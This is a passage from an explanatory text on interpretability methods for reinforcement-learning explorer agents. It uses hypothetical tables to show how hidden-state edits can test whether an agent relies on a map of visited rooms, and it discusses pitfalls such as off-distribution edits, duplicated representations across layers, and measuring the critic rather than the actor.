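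They record its hidden state there in two sets of episodes, one in which it has visited the kitchen and one in which it hasn't. The difference between the two average hidden states, scaled to length 1, is the direction u for "the kitchen has been visited". The sets should match in the number of rooms visited, the last room visited and the number of steps taken. Otherwise u might encode "has seen a lot" or "has just left the kitchen".

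Suppose the reading along u averages 2 after a visit to the kitchen and −2 without one. In fresh buildings, the researchers let the agent visit the kitchen and the bedroom, bring it back to the hall, and subtract 4u from its hidden state. If the policy uses the record, the agent should treat the kitchen as new. The opposite edit marks the unvisited study as visited, so the agent should skip it. Both edits are worth trying because Spies and colleagues found that adding a feature can work better than removing one. As a control, the researchers subtract 4r, where r is a random direction of length 1. This table shows hypothetical first choices in 100 trials per row.

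| Edit | Kitchen (visited) | Bedroom (visited) | Bathroom (new) | Study (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Kitchen marked unvisited | 32 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Study marked visited | 8 | 9 | 75 | 8 |
| Random direction, same size | 6 | 5 | 44 | 45 |

The kitchen goes from 5 choices to 32, a rise of more than five standard errors. The bathroom and study lose some choices to it but remain as popular as each other, and the agent still avoids the bedroom. The edit has therefore changed the kitchen's status without changing the agent's other preferences. If all four rooms had ended up with about 25 choices each, the edit would more likely have erased the whole record. The last row should average over many random directions, because Bush and colleagues got such varied results from them.

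These choices would show that the agent uses a record of the kitchen, but not that it has a map, because the record might be a single flag meaning "don't take that door". To distinguish a map from a flag, the researchers can repeat the edit with the agent elsewhere in the building. Suppose the kitchen also has a back door to the bedroom, and a corridor at the far end of the building has two exits that are equally good for reaching the unvisited rooms. The shortest way to the kitchen is through the left exit, although this route leads away from the kitchen at first. The next table, also hypothetical, shows how often in 100 trials the agent takes the exit that leads to the kitchen. The last three columns show what marking the kitchen unvisited would do under each explanation.

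| Place and exit | No edit | Random direction | Map | Single flag | No use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, kitchen door | 5 | 6 | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Bedroom, back door | 10 | 11 | 55 | 10 | 9 |
| Far corridor, left exit | 50 | 49 | 80 | 51 | 50 |

A flag attached to the hall door changes only the first row, while a record that the policy doesn't use changes nothing. An agent with a list of visited coordinates but no knowledge of how the rooms connect might pass in the hall and the bedroom, but in the corridor it would tend to choose the right exit, which points towards the kitchen. Only an agent that uses the connections should favour the left exit. The researchers could then close the left route while the agent watches and see whether its preference switches to the right exit.

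If the network stores rooms relative to the agent, the direction u that encodes "kitchen visited" in its hidden state may differ from place to place, such as between the hall and the corridor. The researchers should therefore find u separately at each place before concluding that the agent has only a flag.

### When an edit misleads

An edit can push the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen even when each value in the edit is normal on its own. Suppose a network's natural activity fills a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found measurable shifts of this kind with three common types of intervention. The shift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect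 the rest of the network. But it can also activate a normally dormant pathway that produces the predicted behaviour. For example, an explorer that has just left the kitchen might turn round in response to any strange internal state, and so walk back into the kitchen whether or not it uses a map.

To reduce this problem, researchers should first choose an edit that is consistent with the rest of the episode. For example, they shouldn't mark the kitchen unvisited while the agent is standing in it, or when it has visited a room that it could only have reached through the kitchen. They should set the reading to a value that occurs in real episodes and check that the edited state is about as close to natural states as those are to one another. Trying several strengths also helps, since edits in Sokoban failed when they were too weak or too strong. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem further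 by adding a training penalty that keeps edited states close to natural ones.

An edit that works may still not recreate a state that the network normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this problem with a task in which each state has a visible part and a hidden bit that depends on the order of earlier moves. Changing only the hidden bit changes what should follow the next move. An explorer's later choices can test the same thing. After the edit sends it back into the kitchen, it should leave again and continue to the rooms it has not yet visited.

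Duplicate copies cause the opposite error, making information that the policy uses look unused. When Li and colleagues edited one layer's representation of a disc in their Othello network, the next layer could change it back, using information that the edit hadn't affected. They solved this by repeating the edit in every later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that researchers may be able to read a world model at one layer but need to edit several to control it. Copies might also explain why, when Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes, replacing activity at any single layer never changed its moves.

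An explorer with a transformer, like the drone that Goli and colleagues trained, could rebuild the record from stored frames of the kitchen. The researchers should therefore train a new probe and apply it to the network a few steps after the edit. If the result is "visited" again, the failed edit is little evidence about whether the policy uses the record. They can then repeat the edit at later steps and layers, and in the stored frames if necessary. Chawla and colleagues warn that editing every layer at once may be too strong, so it is better to start with one layer and add others only as needed. The random control should receive the same number of edits.

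A third mistake is to measure the wrong output. Under a first-visit reward, marking the kitchen unvisited should raise the critic's estimate. If the kitchen is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, the extra reward is worth up to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. That increase could occur even if the actor ignored the record. Researchers therefore need to measure the agent's movement probabilities and the rooms it enters. They have to edit the actor's recurrent network if it is separate from the critic's. If the actor and critic share layers, researchers can record both outputs after the same edit. If the critic's estimate rises by about 0.90 while the agent's choices stay the same at every place tested, and the edit hasn't been undone, probably only the critic uses the record.
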